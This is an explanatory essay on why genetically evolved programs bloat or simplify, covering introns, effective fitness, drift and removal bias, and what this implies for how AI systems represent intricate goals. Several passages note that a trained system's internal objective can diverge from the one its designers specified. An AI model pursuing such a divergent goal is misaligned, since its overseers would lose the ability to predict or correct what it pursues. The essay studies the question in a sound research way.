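# Why evolved programs bloat or simplify, and what that implies for goal representations in AI systems

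## Evolved programs, code growth and goal representations

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that evolves a population of computer programs by selection, recombination and mutation. The user supplies building blocks and a way of scoring programs. The search assembles programs from the blocks, breeds from those that score well, and stops when one is good enough or time runs out. Nichael Cramer published evolved programs of the modern, tree-shaped kind in 1985, and John Koza's series of books, beginning in 1992, turned the idea into a research field. Engineers have used GP to fit formulas to data, design electrical circuits and control industrial equipment.

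In the early 1990s, genetic programming (GP) researchers noticed that evolved programs kept getting longer, often well after they had stopped getting better, and called this growth bloat. Bloat is relevant to AI because developers also shape AI systems by optimisation, and many want those systems to pursue detailed goals. Bloat seems to suggest that optimisation allows detail and even adds it. But GP practitioners can also make programs shrink by penalising size, which suggests the reverse. Whether either lesson applies to AI depends on what grows in an evolved program and why.

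### Breeding programs

In the standard form of GP, a program is a tree. The expression `max(x+x, x+3*y)` has `max` at the root, two additions below it, and variables and constants at the leaves. Every branch is a complete expression with a value, so the computer can replace any branch with another and the program will still run. To ensure this, designers redefine operations that could crash the program. Division, for example, usually returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

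A program's fitness is its score, which the system computes by running the program on a set of test inputs and comparing the outputs with what the user wanted. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the fitness measure as the main and often the only way to give the system "a high-level statement of the problem's requirements". Anything the user wants but leaves out of the score does not influence the search.

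Programs become parents based on their fitness, most often through tournament selection, in which the system draws a few programs at random, say seven, and the best of them becomes a parent. Only the ranking counts, so a program slightly better than its rivals wins as surely as one far better. A mediocre program occasionally wins because the draw contains nothing stronger. Under an older alternative, fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the population's total fitness.

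Most children, traditionally about 90 per cent, come from subtree crossover. The system picks a random node in each of two parents, copies the first parent, and replaces the branch at its chosen node with a copy of the branch at the second parent's chosen node. Subtree mutation replaces the branch with a randomly generated one instead. It typically produces about 1 per cent of children, and the rest of the new generation consists of unaltered copies of selected programs.

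The *Field Guide* shows the whole cycle in a toy run with four programs. The target is the curve x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1, and each program's score is its total error at 21 points. The random starting programs compute x + 1 (error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7). For the next generation, the system copies x + 1 unchanged and mutates the constant 2 into the constant 1, which cuts that program's error to 11.0. One crossover produces x again. The other replaces an `x` leaf in the tree `1 + x*x` with the branch `x+1` from another parent. The result is `1 + (x+1)*x`, which equals the target exactly. Real runs use hundreds or thousands of programs and seldom find an exact solution this quickly.

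### Code that does nothing

Three of the four random programs in that run contained unnecessary code from the start. The tree for x + 1 was `(x+1) - 0`, the constant 2 was `2 + 0`, and the tree for x was x multiplied by −1 − (−2), which equals 1. GP researchers divide a program's nodes into active code, which affects the output, and inactive code, which can be removed without changing the output. Inactive code is also called introns, by analogy with non-coding stretches of DNA. The standard examples are `0*X`, `X-X` and `if(false) X`, where `X` is a branch of any size.

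These examples differ in whether changing the inactive code can affect the output. In `0*X` and `if(false) X`, crossover could replace `X` with a branch of a thousand nodes without changing the output, as long as the `0` or `false` stays in place. `X-X` contributes nothing only while the two copies match, so a mutation in one of them can make the result nonzero. Deleting the `- 0` from `(x+1) - 0` leaves the output unchanged, but replacing the 0 with `x` reduces the program to the constant 1. Definitions of "intron" differ on whether to include code that could affect the output if changed. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, reserves the word for subtrees that cannot affect the output even when crossover modifies them, while *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) applies it to any part of a program that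 does not influence the final output.

Whether code is inactive can also depend on the tests. Poli and colleagues open their book with a sample program containing a branch that runs only if x is greater than 15.43. If the test inputs all lie between −1 and 1, the branch never runs during testing and affects fitness no more than `if(false) X` does. But a user who later enters x = 20 will get the branch's output.

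### How far programs grow

Poli and colleagues define bloat as program growth "without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Growth alone does not count, because starting programs are small and random, and a hard problem may need a larger program.

By their account, average program size often stays roughly level for several generations and then grows rapidly, usually without a matching rise in fitness. Ordinary runs do not show how far this growth can go, because users typically stop them after ten to fifty generations and commonly cap program size or depth.

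Langdon evolved populations of 500 programs for thousands of generations on the six-input multiplexer, a small logic problem in which two inputs select which of the other four to pass to the output. There are only 64 possible inputs, so he tested every program on all of them. In one run, the entire population had perfect scores by generation 312. The trees kept growing, with long periods of shrinkage in between, until generation 5,355, when a crossover hit the million-node limit and ended the run. Langdon sampled the effective code every hundred generations, and it averaged 497 nodes.

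With the limit lifted, he evolved trees of more than a hundred million nodes. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, later ran a curve-fitting problem for up to a million generations and evolved programs of almost 400 million instructions.

Length alone is a poor test for bloat. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* describes runs of 100,000 generations on a chaotic time series, using programs written as lists of instructions instead of trees. The programs reached four million instructions, but the runs typically produced hundreds of fitness improvements in their later stages, so some of that growth may have been useful.

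### What the mean size depends on

There is a simple piece of accounting that every explanation of bloat has to respect. A child's size equals the size of its first parent, minus the branch that crossover removes, plus the branch that it inserts. Call crossover symmetric if the rule for choosing the cut points does not depend on which parent comes first. The removed branch and the inserted branch then come from the same distribution, and on average they cancel. The expected size of a child is simply the expected size of a selected parent. Poli and colleagues give the result as the size evolution equation:

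E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t+1) is the mean program size in the next generation, E marks an expected value, ℓ runs over all program sizes, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection in generation t picks a program of size ℓ. Subtracting the present mean gives the expected change:

E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

where Φ(ℓ, t) is the proportion of the current population that has size ℓ.

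Suppose four programs have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40, with fitnesses 1, 2, 2 and 3 (higher is better). Their mean size is 25. The fitnesses add up to 8, so fitness-proportional selection picks the programs with probabilities 1/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 3/8.

| Size ℓ | Fitness | Share of population Φ | Selection probability p | ℓ × p | ℓ × (p − Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
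| 20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.50 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 15.00 | +5.00 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 1 | 28.75 | +3.75 |

The expected mean size in the next generation is 28.75. Crossover will spread individual sizes widely around that mean, but the rise of 3.75 comes entirely from selection. If all four programs had been equally fit, the expected mean would have stayed at 25.

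Stronger selection moves the mean further. With tournaments of two (drawing with replacement and breaking ties at random), the same four programs give an expected mean of about 30.6, and with tournaments of seven, about 38. This agrees with Walter Tackett's 1994 conclusion, as reported in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), that average growth is proportional to selection pressure and that bloat does not occur when selection ignores fitness. Langdon also found no bloat when he switched selection off. Tree size rose and fell with no lasting trend, and a population that reached very small trees stayed there.

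The equation does not explain bloat. The longest program in the example is the fittest only by assumption, and a theory of bloat has to explain why longer programs would tend to be fitter in a real run, even among programs that all solve the problem. Langdon's converged populations show how slight the advantage can be. After generation 312 nearly every program had a perfect score, but in most generations crossover still produced one or two children that scored lower. These children tended to be smaller than average, and discarding them in tournaments was enough to keep the trees growing over thousands of generations. Researchers disagree about why longer programs have an advantage. Inactive code may protect the working parts from damage, long programs may outnumber short ones at any given fitness, or crossover may harm small programs more.

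The accounting also depends on symmetric crossover, which newer systems have dropped. In several of them a language model writes the edits, and it need not delete as much as it adds, so programs can grow through the edits themselves, even without selection. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that language models tend to write more complex code under repeated prompting, and that the extra complexity sometimes hurts performance. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a model to evolve short pieces of code that choose parents for another evolutionary search. In the variant that gave the model no expert advice and no breakdown of scores by dataset, the best program had a median length of 211 lines. Adding length controls to that variant cut the median to 36 lines, while the score barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81. The extra 175 lines brought no gain in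 score, so they count as bloat, though each figure comes from only three runs with a wide spread.

Evolved programs do not always bloat. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents. On mathematics tasks, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times its starting length. On competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, it ended at about the length it began with. One reason may be that useless code had few chances to accumulate, because the chain of parents from the final program back to the starting one had a median depth of only six on the mathematics tasks and four on the programming tasks.

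### Goals on paper and goals inside a system

So far "goal" has meant the fitness function, but for AI systems it can mean either a goal specification or a goal representation. A goal specification is what the designers want a system to pursue, as they have written it down or as they reward it. A goal representation is whatever inside the system encodes what it pursues. The search that produced the evolved program `1 + (x+1)*x` had a clear specification, which was to minimise the error against a curve, but the program only computes the right numbers and contains nothing that represents an error or a target. A maze-running program that stored the position of the exit and compared routes by how close they came to it would contain a goal representation. Most of the evidence on bloat concerns programs without goal representations, so applying it to goals requires an argument.

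An AI system's goal can be represented explicitly, in a separate component that could be identified and edited, or implicitly, across the parameters that produce its behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, as a system whose goal is easy to identify. The paper argues that a single network without a separate model could still plan towards goals represented implicitly in its weights and activations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective a system uses in its own internal search from the "behavioral objective" that an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Neither has to match the objective the designers trained for.

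Real networks fall between the extremes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese and found 11 channels that track where the cheese is. Changing a single activation was enough to steer the network towards a different place. They still describe its goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", because no channel holds the goal alone and the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

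Language models complicate the picture because their goals often arrive as text. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small programming tasks and looked for an internal state that comes before the action, fits different means to the same end, and lasts until the action is done. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They could read the next sub-task from those outputs, in words, about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the preceding line and more than 90 per cent of the time a few tokens before the model began writing the code. When they transplanted the state into a program in another language, it triggered the same operation in up to 96 per cent of cases. Disabling the 122 heads did little harm, and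 performance fell sharply only when the researchers disabled 250, so the model has other routes to the same information.

Their account of how the state lasts matters more for the question of intricate goals. As it writes, the model seems to keep going back to the task description in the prompt and comparing it with the code so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. In that case, training can strengthen or weaken the mechanism that reads the goal's details, but it can't erode the details themselves, because they are in the prompt.

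Some researchers doubt that networks contain goal representations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then training another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that "goals are not directly encoded". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because sorting points into two classes is a very simple goal, and failing to read a task from raw weights does not rule out reading it from a network's activity while it works, which is where Sen Sharma and colleagues looked.

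Behaviour alone also reveals little about an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents. When they placed a useless key in a grid that a language model had to cross, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. An observer could attribute this to a stray goal or to distraction, and the route across the grid would look the same either way.

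### What makes a goal intricate

An intricate goal has many clauses, exceptions to some of them, and conditions that seldom apply. For example, a system that manages a hospital's drug supply might have instructions to reorder any drug that falls below a week's stock, unless that drug has been recalled. It should quarantine recalled stock, but may release it to patients who have no alternative if a doctor signs for it. On most days only the reordering rule has any effect.

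Optimisation might keep a structure like this if losing any part of it would lower the score. It might instead pad the structure with code that has no effect. Programs in Langdon's populations had about 500 working nodes among hundreds of thousands of idle ones, and a system that grew this way would be larger without having a richer goal. Optimisation might also strip the structure down to the reordering rule. We can't tell these outcomes apart by length, because a short program can contain every clause, while a very long one may be mostly padding such as `0*X` around a single clause.

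The recall clause is the hard case because, if no recall occurs during training, a system with the clause earns the same score as one without it. Like the branch that runs only when x exceeds 15.43, the clause is then neither favored nor disfavored by selection on the score alone. Whether it survives depends on other factors, such as how often random changes hit it, whether size is penalized, and whether it shares machinery with something that training does reward.

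## Inactive code as protection against damage

Most changes to a good program make it worse. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf recorded how crossover affected fitness in an early generation of a curve-fitting run. The most common outcome was a child with at least twice its parent's error, and the next most common was no change in fitness. Of two equally fit programs, the one with more children of unchanged fitness will have more descendants, because damaged children seldom become parents.

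The protective hypothesis holds that programs bloat because inactive code protects their children from damage. When a larger share of a program's nodes lies in inactive branches, such as the `X` in `0*X`, more of its children work as well as it did, and they inherit those branches. Padded programs therefore become more common over the generations, although the padding never improves a program's score.

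Walter Tackett credited Andrew Singleton with the idea that inactive code protects against damage, and other researchers soon gave it a mathematical form. *Genetic Programming and Redundancy* (Blickle and Thiele, 1994) described a feedback loop. Trees with more redundant code are more likely to survive crossover, so redundant code spreads. Crossover then cuts into redundant code more often, which raises the survival rate again.

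McPhee and Miller proved in *Accurate Replication in Genetic Programming* (1995), for certain specific cases, that among fit programs, larger trees more often have children that compute the same thing as their parents. The restriction to fit programs matters because accurately copying a bad program brings no advantage. The expected growth did not appear in some of their experiments, and they concluded that it was common but not universal. They also found that large inert branches made a solution harder to discover but helped the population converge on it afterward.

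### Effective fitness

Nordin and Banzhaf put the argument into a formula for how common a program will be in the next generation, assuming fitness-proportional selection:

P(j, t+1) ≈ P(j, t) × (f(j) / f̄(t)) × (1 − p_c × (Ce(j) / Ca(j)) × p_d(j))

P(j, t) is program j's share of the population in generation t, f(j) is its fitness (higher is better), and f̄(t) is the population's average fitness. The crossover rate p_c is the chance that a selected program undergoes crossover. Ca(j) is the program's total length and Ce(j) is the length of its active code, so Ce(j)/Ca(j) is the chance that a randomly placed cut lands in active code. p_d(j) is the chance that a cut in active code lowers fitness.

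Selection multiplies the program's share by f(j)/f̄(t), and the final bracket is the fraction of copies that still work after crossover. Multiplying fitness by that bracket gives what Nordin and Banzhaf call effective fitness:

fe(j) = f(j) − p_c × f(j) × (Ce(j) / Ca(j)) × p_d(j)

This is ordinary fitness minus the expected loss to crossover. It is slightly too low because it leaves out the rare crossovers that recreate the program.

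Suppose p_c is 0.9, p_d is 0.8, and a program has fitness 10 and 20 active nodes. If it also has 20 inactive nodes, its effective fitness is 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 6.4. With 180 inactive nodes, its effective fitness is 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 9.28, so the longer version leaves 45 per cent more working copies. Doubling the total length to 400 nodes raises effective fitness only to 9.64, so most of the benefit comes from the early padding.

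Under the formula, having less active code can also raise a program's effective fitness, even if it lowers its fitness. Suppose ten of the 20 active nodes handle an exception, and losing them would reduce fitness from 10 to 9. With 20 inactive nodes, the stripped program has an effective fitness of 9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.333 × 0.8) = 6.84, compared with 6.4 for the full program. The less capable program spreads because it is less likely to be damaged. With 180 inactive nodes, the full program has the higher effective fitness, 9.28 compared with 8.66. The same is true with any number of inactive nodes from 49 up.

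Inactive code can help a complex program keep its detail. Nordin and Banzhaf observed that inactive blocks sometimes had to be many times the size of the useful ones before the search could find an exact solution. When they set a tight limit on program length, only shortening the active code could still reduce the risk of damage. This occasionally sped up the search, but often the runs never reached an optimal solution.

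Active code can also get shorter without losing any function. If a ten-node block appears three times, it takes up 30 active nodes. Moving it into a subroutine leaves one copy of the block and three calls. If each call takes one node and the subroutine adds two nodes of overhead, the total is 15. Nordin and Banzhaf suggest that this saving helps explain why evolved programs use subroutines when they are available.

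Padding protects only code that affects the score. Nordin and Banzhaf use the term "local intron" for code that is inactive only on the test inputs. The hospital system's recall clause is a local intron when training includes no recall. It counts towards Ca but not Ce, and a cut inside it doesn't change the score. The untested clause is therefore part of the padding, and makes cuts less likely to hit the rules that training does test.

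### What the program lengths did

Nordin and Banzhaf tested their account on programs for a simple register machine, written as strings of 32-bit instructions that add, subtract or multiply. The task was to match ten points on a polynomial with large constants. In a population of 2,000, crossover swapped runs of whole instructions between programs. Nordin and Banzhaf measured a program's active length by replacing each instruction in turn with one that did nothing and checking whether any output changed. This method wrongly counts instructions that cancel each other as active, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it, but these were rare after the first generations.

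Fitness improved quickly between generations 2 and 7, while length changed little. As the improvement slowed, active length fell, and then total length began to grow exponentially while active length stayed small. After generation 15, crossover did less harm as the inactive share rose. This fits the formula, but the timing is only a correlation. Programs that grew for some other reason would also fill up with inactive code, and each cut would do less damage. The formula also does not obviously predict exponential growth, since each doubling in length brings a smaller benefit than the last.

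### Damage per program and damage per node

The protective hypothesis depends on how the number of changes to a program scales with its size. Standard subtree crossover makes one cut in each parent, whatever the parent's size, so adding inactive nodes makes the cut less likely to fall in active code. If every node instead has its own fixed chance of mutating, a longer program undergoes more mutations, and its active nodes are as likely to mutate as before.

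With A active nodes, I inactive nodes and m mutations at randomly chosen nodes, the chance that at least one mutation hits active code is 1 − (I / (A + I))^m. With a separate chance r for every node, it is 1 − (1 − r)^A, and the number of inactive nodes drops out. For a program with 20 active nodes, the chance of a hit on active code is:

| Inactive nodes | One mutation per program | Four mutations per program | 1% chance per node |
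|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 50% | 93.8% | 18.2% |
| 180 | 10% | 34.4% | 18.2% |
| 1,980 | 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% |

When each node has its own chance of being damaged, inactive code gives no protection, but having less active code still does. In the earlier example of the program with the ten-node exception, if each node has a 2 per cent chance of mutating and any hit on active code is fatal, the full program survives intact 66.8 per cent of the time and the stripped one 81.7 per cent. Multiplying by their fitnesses of 10 and 9 gives about 6.7 and 7.4, so selection favours the stripped program. An intricate structure is worse off under this kind of damage, because every active part adds to the risk and inactive code cannot offset it.

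If protection drives growth, programs that undergo more mutations should grow faster, because inactive code improves their chance of escaping damage by a larger factor. In the table, going from 20 to 180 inactive nodes raises that chance from 50 to 90 per cent with one mutation per program, a factor of 1.8. With four mutations, it rises from about 6 to 66 per cent, a factor of more than ten.

Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested this in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002). They added a fixed number of single-node mutations per program to ordinary evolution with crossover, and ran 50 trials. Programs grew more when they received more mutations, and the differences became statistically significant during the runs.

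Swapping one node for another of the same kind does not change a program's size, so the mutations could not have lengthened the programs directly. They also do not change how many long and short programs exist or which branches crossover removes and inserts, the factors that rival explanations rely on. Soule and Heckendorn concluded that only protection explains the extra growth. Their experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis because they varied the amount of damage instead of only observing that inactive code and program length rise together. It shows that protection can add to growth, but not how much it adds in an ordinary run without these mutations.

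### Growth without protective code

In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) found that program trees grew more when he kept inviable code, which stays inactive no matter what changes inside it, from spreading through the population. If programs grew because inactive code protects them, they should have grown less. Luke argued that inviable code accumulates because trees grow, not the other way round. In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), he attributed growth instead to the depth at which crossover or mutation occurs.

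Luke's result shows that programs in tree-based GP can grow without inviable code. Protection could still have an effect, because programs can keep other inactive code, such as `X-X`, which stays inactive after some changes but not others. Protection could also add to growth in one population while a different mechanism drives growth in another. Soule and Heckendorn's mutations and Luke's ban on inviable code are different interventions, so their results can both be right.

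In *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, Harries and Smith (1998) built components designed to do nothing into their program trees, which made inactive code easier to measure. They found that introns did cause growth, but removing them only slowed it. This is hard to reconcile with either the view that protection is the whole explanation or the view that introns are a mere by-product.

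Another approach is to make crossover less harmful, which should make protection less valuable. Tackett tried a gentler form of crossover and saw no reduction in growth, so he rejected the hypothesis early on. Soule and colleagues later used a hill-climbing crossover that admits a child to the population only if it scores better than its parents. Their programs grew much less, mostly because they contained fewer introns, which the researchers attributed to the absence of harmful crossovers.

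Brameier (2004), in *On Linear Genetic Programming*, pointed out a confound. Hill-climbing crossover discards neutral children as well as harmful ones, and improvements are rare, so very few new programs enter the population. This makes the effective crossover rate much lower, so programs rarely change and therefore rarely grow, whatever the cause of growth.

### Harmful changes and neutral changes

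Brameier separated the two kinds of change in programs written as lists of instructions. In his experiments, each mutation inserted or deleted at most one instruction, so large inactive blocks could not appear in one step. He ran 100 trials on each of four problems. In some conditions he discarded every child that scored worse than its parent, and in others he discarded every child that scored the same as its parent. In another, he discarded only children whose mutation fell in disconnected code, meaning instructions whose results never reach the output.

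Average program length, in instructions, was:

| Problem | All changes accepted | Harmful changes rejected | Neutral changes rejected | Changes to disconnected code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat (curve fitting) | 140 | 139 | 38 | 41 |
| Distance (curve fitting) | 78 | 78 | 24 | 25 |
| Spiral (classification) | 128 | 117 | 37 | 69 |
| Three chains (classification) | 132 | 124 | 34 | 80 |

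Rejecting harmful changes made little difference, and Brameier concluded that neutral changes are almost solely responsible for growth when mutations are this small. This does not count against the protective hypothesis. Selection normally eliminates damaged children anyway, so rejecting them at once alters little, and a program with inactive instructions still has more children that survive. Rejecting neutral changes has a much larger effect because it blocks the main route by which inactive instructions enter a program. It also cancels their benefit, since a mutation that lands in them no longer produces an accepted child. The experiment shows that growth needs neutral changes, which the protective hypothesis also predicts.

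Brameier had other reasons to doubt the usual version of the hypothesis. When crossover can exchange large pieces, the rate of harmful changes need not fall during a run, even as inactive code builds up, and programs can grow even without neutral or harmful changes. He suggested that inactive code may reduce the size of the damage as well as its frequency. A ten-instruction segment contains five active instructions on average if half the program is inactive, but only one if nine-tenths is inactive, so exchanging it usually does less harm.

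The classification results are more informative about intricate structure, because programs for these problems could use conditional branches to handle many special cases. When Brameier rejected all neutral changes, the average error rose from 13.6 to 20.0 on the spiral problem and from 15.5 to 24.6 on the three chains problem. The connected code shrank by about half in both cases, from 64 to 31 instructions and from 57 to 28. On the curve-fitting problems, however, error fell or barely changed.

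When he rejected only changes to disconnected code, the classification programs lost most of that code without losing accuracy. Error was 13.1 on the spiral problem and 12.9 on three chains, and connected code averaged 62 and 71 instructions. Some of those instructions may have been inactive, because a branch that never runs in testing can still be connected to the output. Even so, the programs handled many cases without much disconnected code. They seem to have needed the freedom to change connected code without an immediate gain in score.

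### Systems without ordinary crossover

Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, removed crossover altogether. Their system uses a grammar, a set of weighted rules for building expressions. Every generation, it writes 500 programs from scratch, choosing rules in proportion to their weights. It then raises the weights of rules that appear in the two best programs and lowers those of rules in the two worst. Programs have no offspring, so information passes from one generation to the next only through the weights.

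Ratle and Sebag reasoned that if introns were useful in themselves, their new system would either produce them or perform badly without them. It did neither when tested on finding the law of motion of a spring and damper under constant force. Average program size stayed almost constant over 20 runs, while standard GP programs first shrank and then grew exponentially. With the same budget of two million evaluations, the better version of the new system found the exact law in 5 of the 20 runs, and standard GP never found it. Ratle and Sebag suggested that intron growth might be a side effect of crossover.

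The protective hypothesis predicts this result, because without offspring there is nothing for inactive code to protect. But the system also lacks the cutting and splicing to which rival theories attribute growth, so the experiment cannot distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. The result is evidence against the broader claim that any search that selects programs by fitness must accumulate introns, though it comes from a single problem.

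Cartesian GP retains inheritance but fixes the length of the genome. Each program is a graph in which every node applies an operation to the inputs or to the results of earlier nodes. A node is inactive if no path leads from it to the output. Evolution can connect and disconnect nodes but cannot add new ones, so a program can become less exposed to damage only by using fewer nodes.

The position of the inactive nodes also matters. Active nodes tend to cluster near the inputs because each node can only take input from earlier ones. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* reviews work in which Goldman and Punch shuffled the active nodes along the genome without changing what the program computed. The evolved programs had more active nodes, and the search converged faster. Nordin and Banzhaf's ratio of active to total length doesn't reflect these differences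 in position, since shuffling leaves it unchanged.

The paper's own experiments tested a form of protection that doesn't depend on inactive code. Ordinary crossover in Cartesian GP can split a node, leaving it with one parent's operation and the other parent's inputs. The experiments compared this with crossover that always moves whole nodes, using ten curve-fitting problems and 50 runs of each method per problem. Keeping nodes whole generally produced better programs, and so did mutation that replaced an entire node instead of altering part of one. Thirty years earlier, Nordin and Banzhaf had proposed restricting where crossover may cut, by analogy with sexual recombination in higher species, which happens only at well-defined points. In their formula, this restriction would lower p_d, the chance that a cut does harm, without changing the proportion of active code. The newer results are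 consistent with that, though the experiments measured the quality of the final programs, not the damage from each cut.

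## Growth from drift and from biased cutting and splicing

Luke's trees grew even when he kept inviable code from spreading, so protection cannot be the only reason longer programs have an advantage. Researchers have proposed four other mechanisms. One, the drift hypothesis, concerns how many programs exist at each length. The other three concern which branches crossover can safely remove, how deep it cuts, and how many tiny programs it makes.

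### More long programs than short ones

The number of possible programs rises steeply with length. Langdon's multiplexer runs used four functions, each with two arguments, and six inputs. A tree with n functions has n + 1 leaves, so there are 4ⁿ ways to choose its functions and 6ⁿ⁺¹ ways to choose its leaves. Multiplying these by the number of possible tree shapes gives the number of programs:

| Nodes | Functions (n) | Tree shapes | Programs |
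|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 144 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 6,912 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 414,720 |

Going from 101 nodes to 103 multiplies the number by about 93.

Langdon and Poli argued in 1997 that good programs are not much rarer among long programs. Above a certain length, which depends on the problem and the fitness level, the proportion of programs with a given fitness hardly changes. If one program in a million has a perfect score at both 101 and 103 nodes, there are 93 times as many perfect programs with 103 nodes as with 101.

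According to the drift hypothesis, programs tend to grow once a search has stopped finding improvements. Nearly every new program is then either as good as the current best or worse, and selection discards the worse ones. The search drifts among equally good programs, most of which are longer than those it already has.

Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the protective explanation, judged it incomplete, and attributed bloat mainly to this imbalance in numbers. They concluded that, in the absence of bias, any search over programs of variable length will generally bloat. Ratle and Sebag's grammar-based search could produce programs of any length and did not bloat, but its rule weights biased it towards particular lengths. Subtree crossover is also biased with respect to length, since without selection it does not tend to lengthen programs, however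 many long ones there are. Drift can cause bloat through crossover only if longer children keep their parents' fitness more often than shorter children do.

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon used the hypothesis to predict how fast programs grow. Most binary trees of a given size have a depth near √(2π × size), so if evolved trees drift towards the most common shapes, their size should be about depth² / 2π. In earlier experiments, average depth had risen by roughly one level per generation. A tree 100 levels deep would have about 1,600 nodes, and one 200 levels deep about 6,400, so doubling the number of generations quadruples the size. The depth formula is less accurate for small trees, and Langdon expected their size to grow more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of generations to the power 1.3.

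Langdon tested the forecast on two problems for up to 600 generations. On a curve-fitting problem, nine of ten populations bloated, and the fitted power rose from about 1.0 in the first 50 generations to 1.9 by generation 400. On the multiplexer problem, the power reached only 1.5. Langdon ruled out chance and short programs as reasons for the shortfall. He attributed it to crossover, which had almost stopped doing damage. In some generations every program had the same fitness, so selection had no differences to act on.

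The tenth curve-fitting population found a good three-node program in generation 7 and never moved away from it. By generation 35, copies of that program made up about 90 per cent of the population. Longer programs of equal fitness presumably existed, but crossover did not produce them.

The forecast describes growth well, but it is weak evidence that drift is the cause. It assumes a steady increase in depth, which Langdon observed but the drift hypothesis does not explain. The shapes of the evolved trees are not decisive either, because repeated crossover also produces random shapes. Langdon presented his account as another way of thinking about growth, with the advantage that it predicts a rate, and did not claim to have refuted the other theories. He noted that the feedback loop in the protective explanation had led to false predictions of exponential growth. Nordin and Banzhaf did see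 exponential growth, but in programs written as lists of instructions, with a different kind of crossover.

### Small cuts and large insertions

Removal bias depends on where inactive code sits in a tree. If a node cannot affect the output, neither can anything below it, so inactive code collects near the leaves, where branches are small. Crossover can safely replace a small inactive branch with one of any size, but removing a large branch is riskier because it is more likely to contain active code.

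Suppose the average branch in a population has five nodes, but the average branch inside inactive code has only three, and 60 per cent of cuts fall in inactive code. On average, those crossovers remove three nodes and insert five, so the children are two nodes longer than their parents and just as fit. The other 40 per cent of cuts must remove eight nodes on average to make the overall average five, so those children are three nodes shorter. The gains and losses cancel (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0), as the size evolution equation requires. But many of the shorter children have lost active code. If selection rejected all the shorter children, the next set of parents would be two nodes longer on average.

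The same should happen with any operation that replaces a section of variable size, including subtree mutation. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Removal Bias*, tested the idea with two forms of nondestructive crossover, which limit the harm crossover can do to the population. Their results supported removal bias and protection as two distinct causes of growth, and they found both in at least two problems.

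Removal bias seems to be a minor factor in a population that has already converged. In a multiplexer run, Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored below the maximum although both parents had perfect scores. About 51 per cent were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30 per cent were larger, and the rest were the same size, so harmful crossovers did tend to remove more code than they added. Parent size had a much larger effect, since 90 per cent of the root-supplying parents were smaller than average. The failed children were small mainly because they came from small parents, in which working code made up a larger share of the program and crossover was more likely to hit it.

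### The depth of the cut

Luke proposed that growth depends on how deep in the tree crossover or mutation occurs. A change far from the root is less likely to hurt the child's chances of survival, and larger trees have deeper nodes. A randomly chosen node is on average 2.3 levels below the root in a full binary tree of 15 nodes, and 5.1 levels below in one of 127. Deeper cuts also remove less. In the 15-node tree, a cut just below the root removes seven nodes, while a cut at the bottom removes one. Luke found that the depth of the change correlates strongly with both the size of the parents and the size of the removed branch. Surviving children therefore tend to have large parents and to have lost only small branches from them.

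This account needs only a reason for deep changes to matter less, and programs need not contain inactive code at the start. Langdon measured one such reason in the multiplexer programs. Each input is 1 in half of the 64 test cases, so it carries 64 bits of information in total. The AND of two different inputs is 1 in only a quarter of the cases and carries about 52 bits. No operation in these programs can increase the information it receives, and most reduce it. Enough operations may remove all of it, so that the branch returns the same value whatever the inputs are. Langdon calls such branches constants. Most changes beneath a constant do not affect its value.

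If code becomes inactive simply because it is deep, inactive code accumulates as trees grow, whatever makes them grow. This fits Luke's view that introns are a symptom of growth. Protection may also contribute, because the constants Langdon found also shield the code above them.

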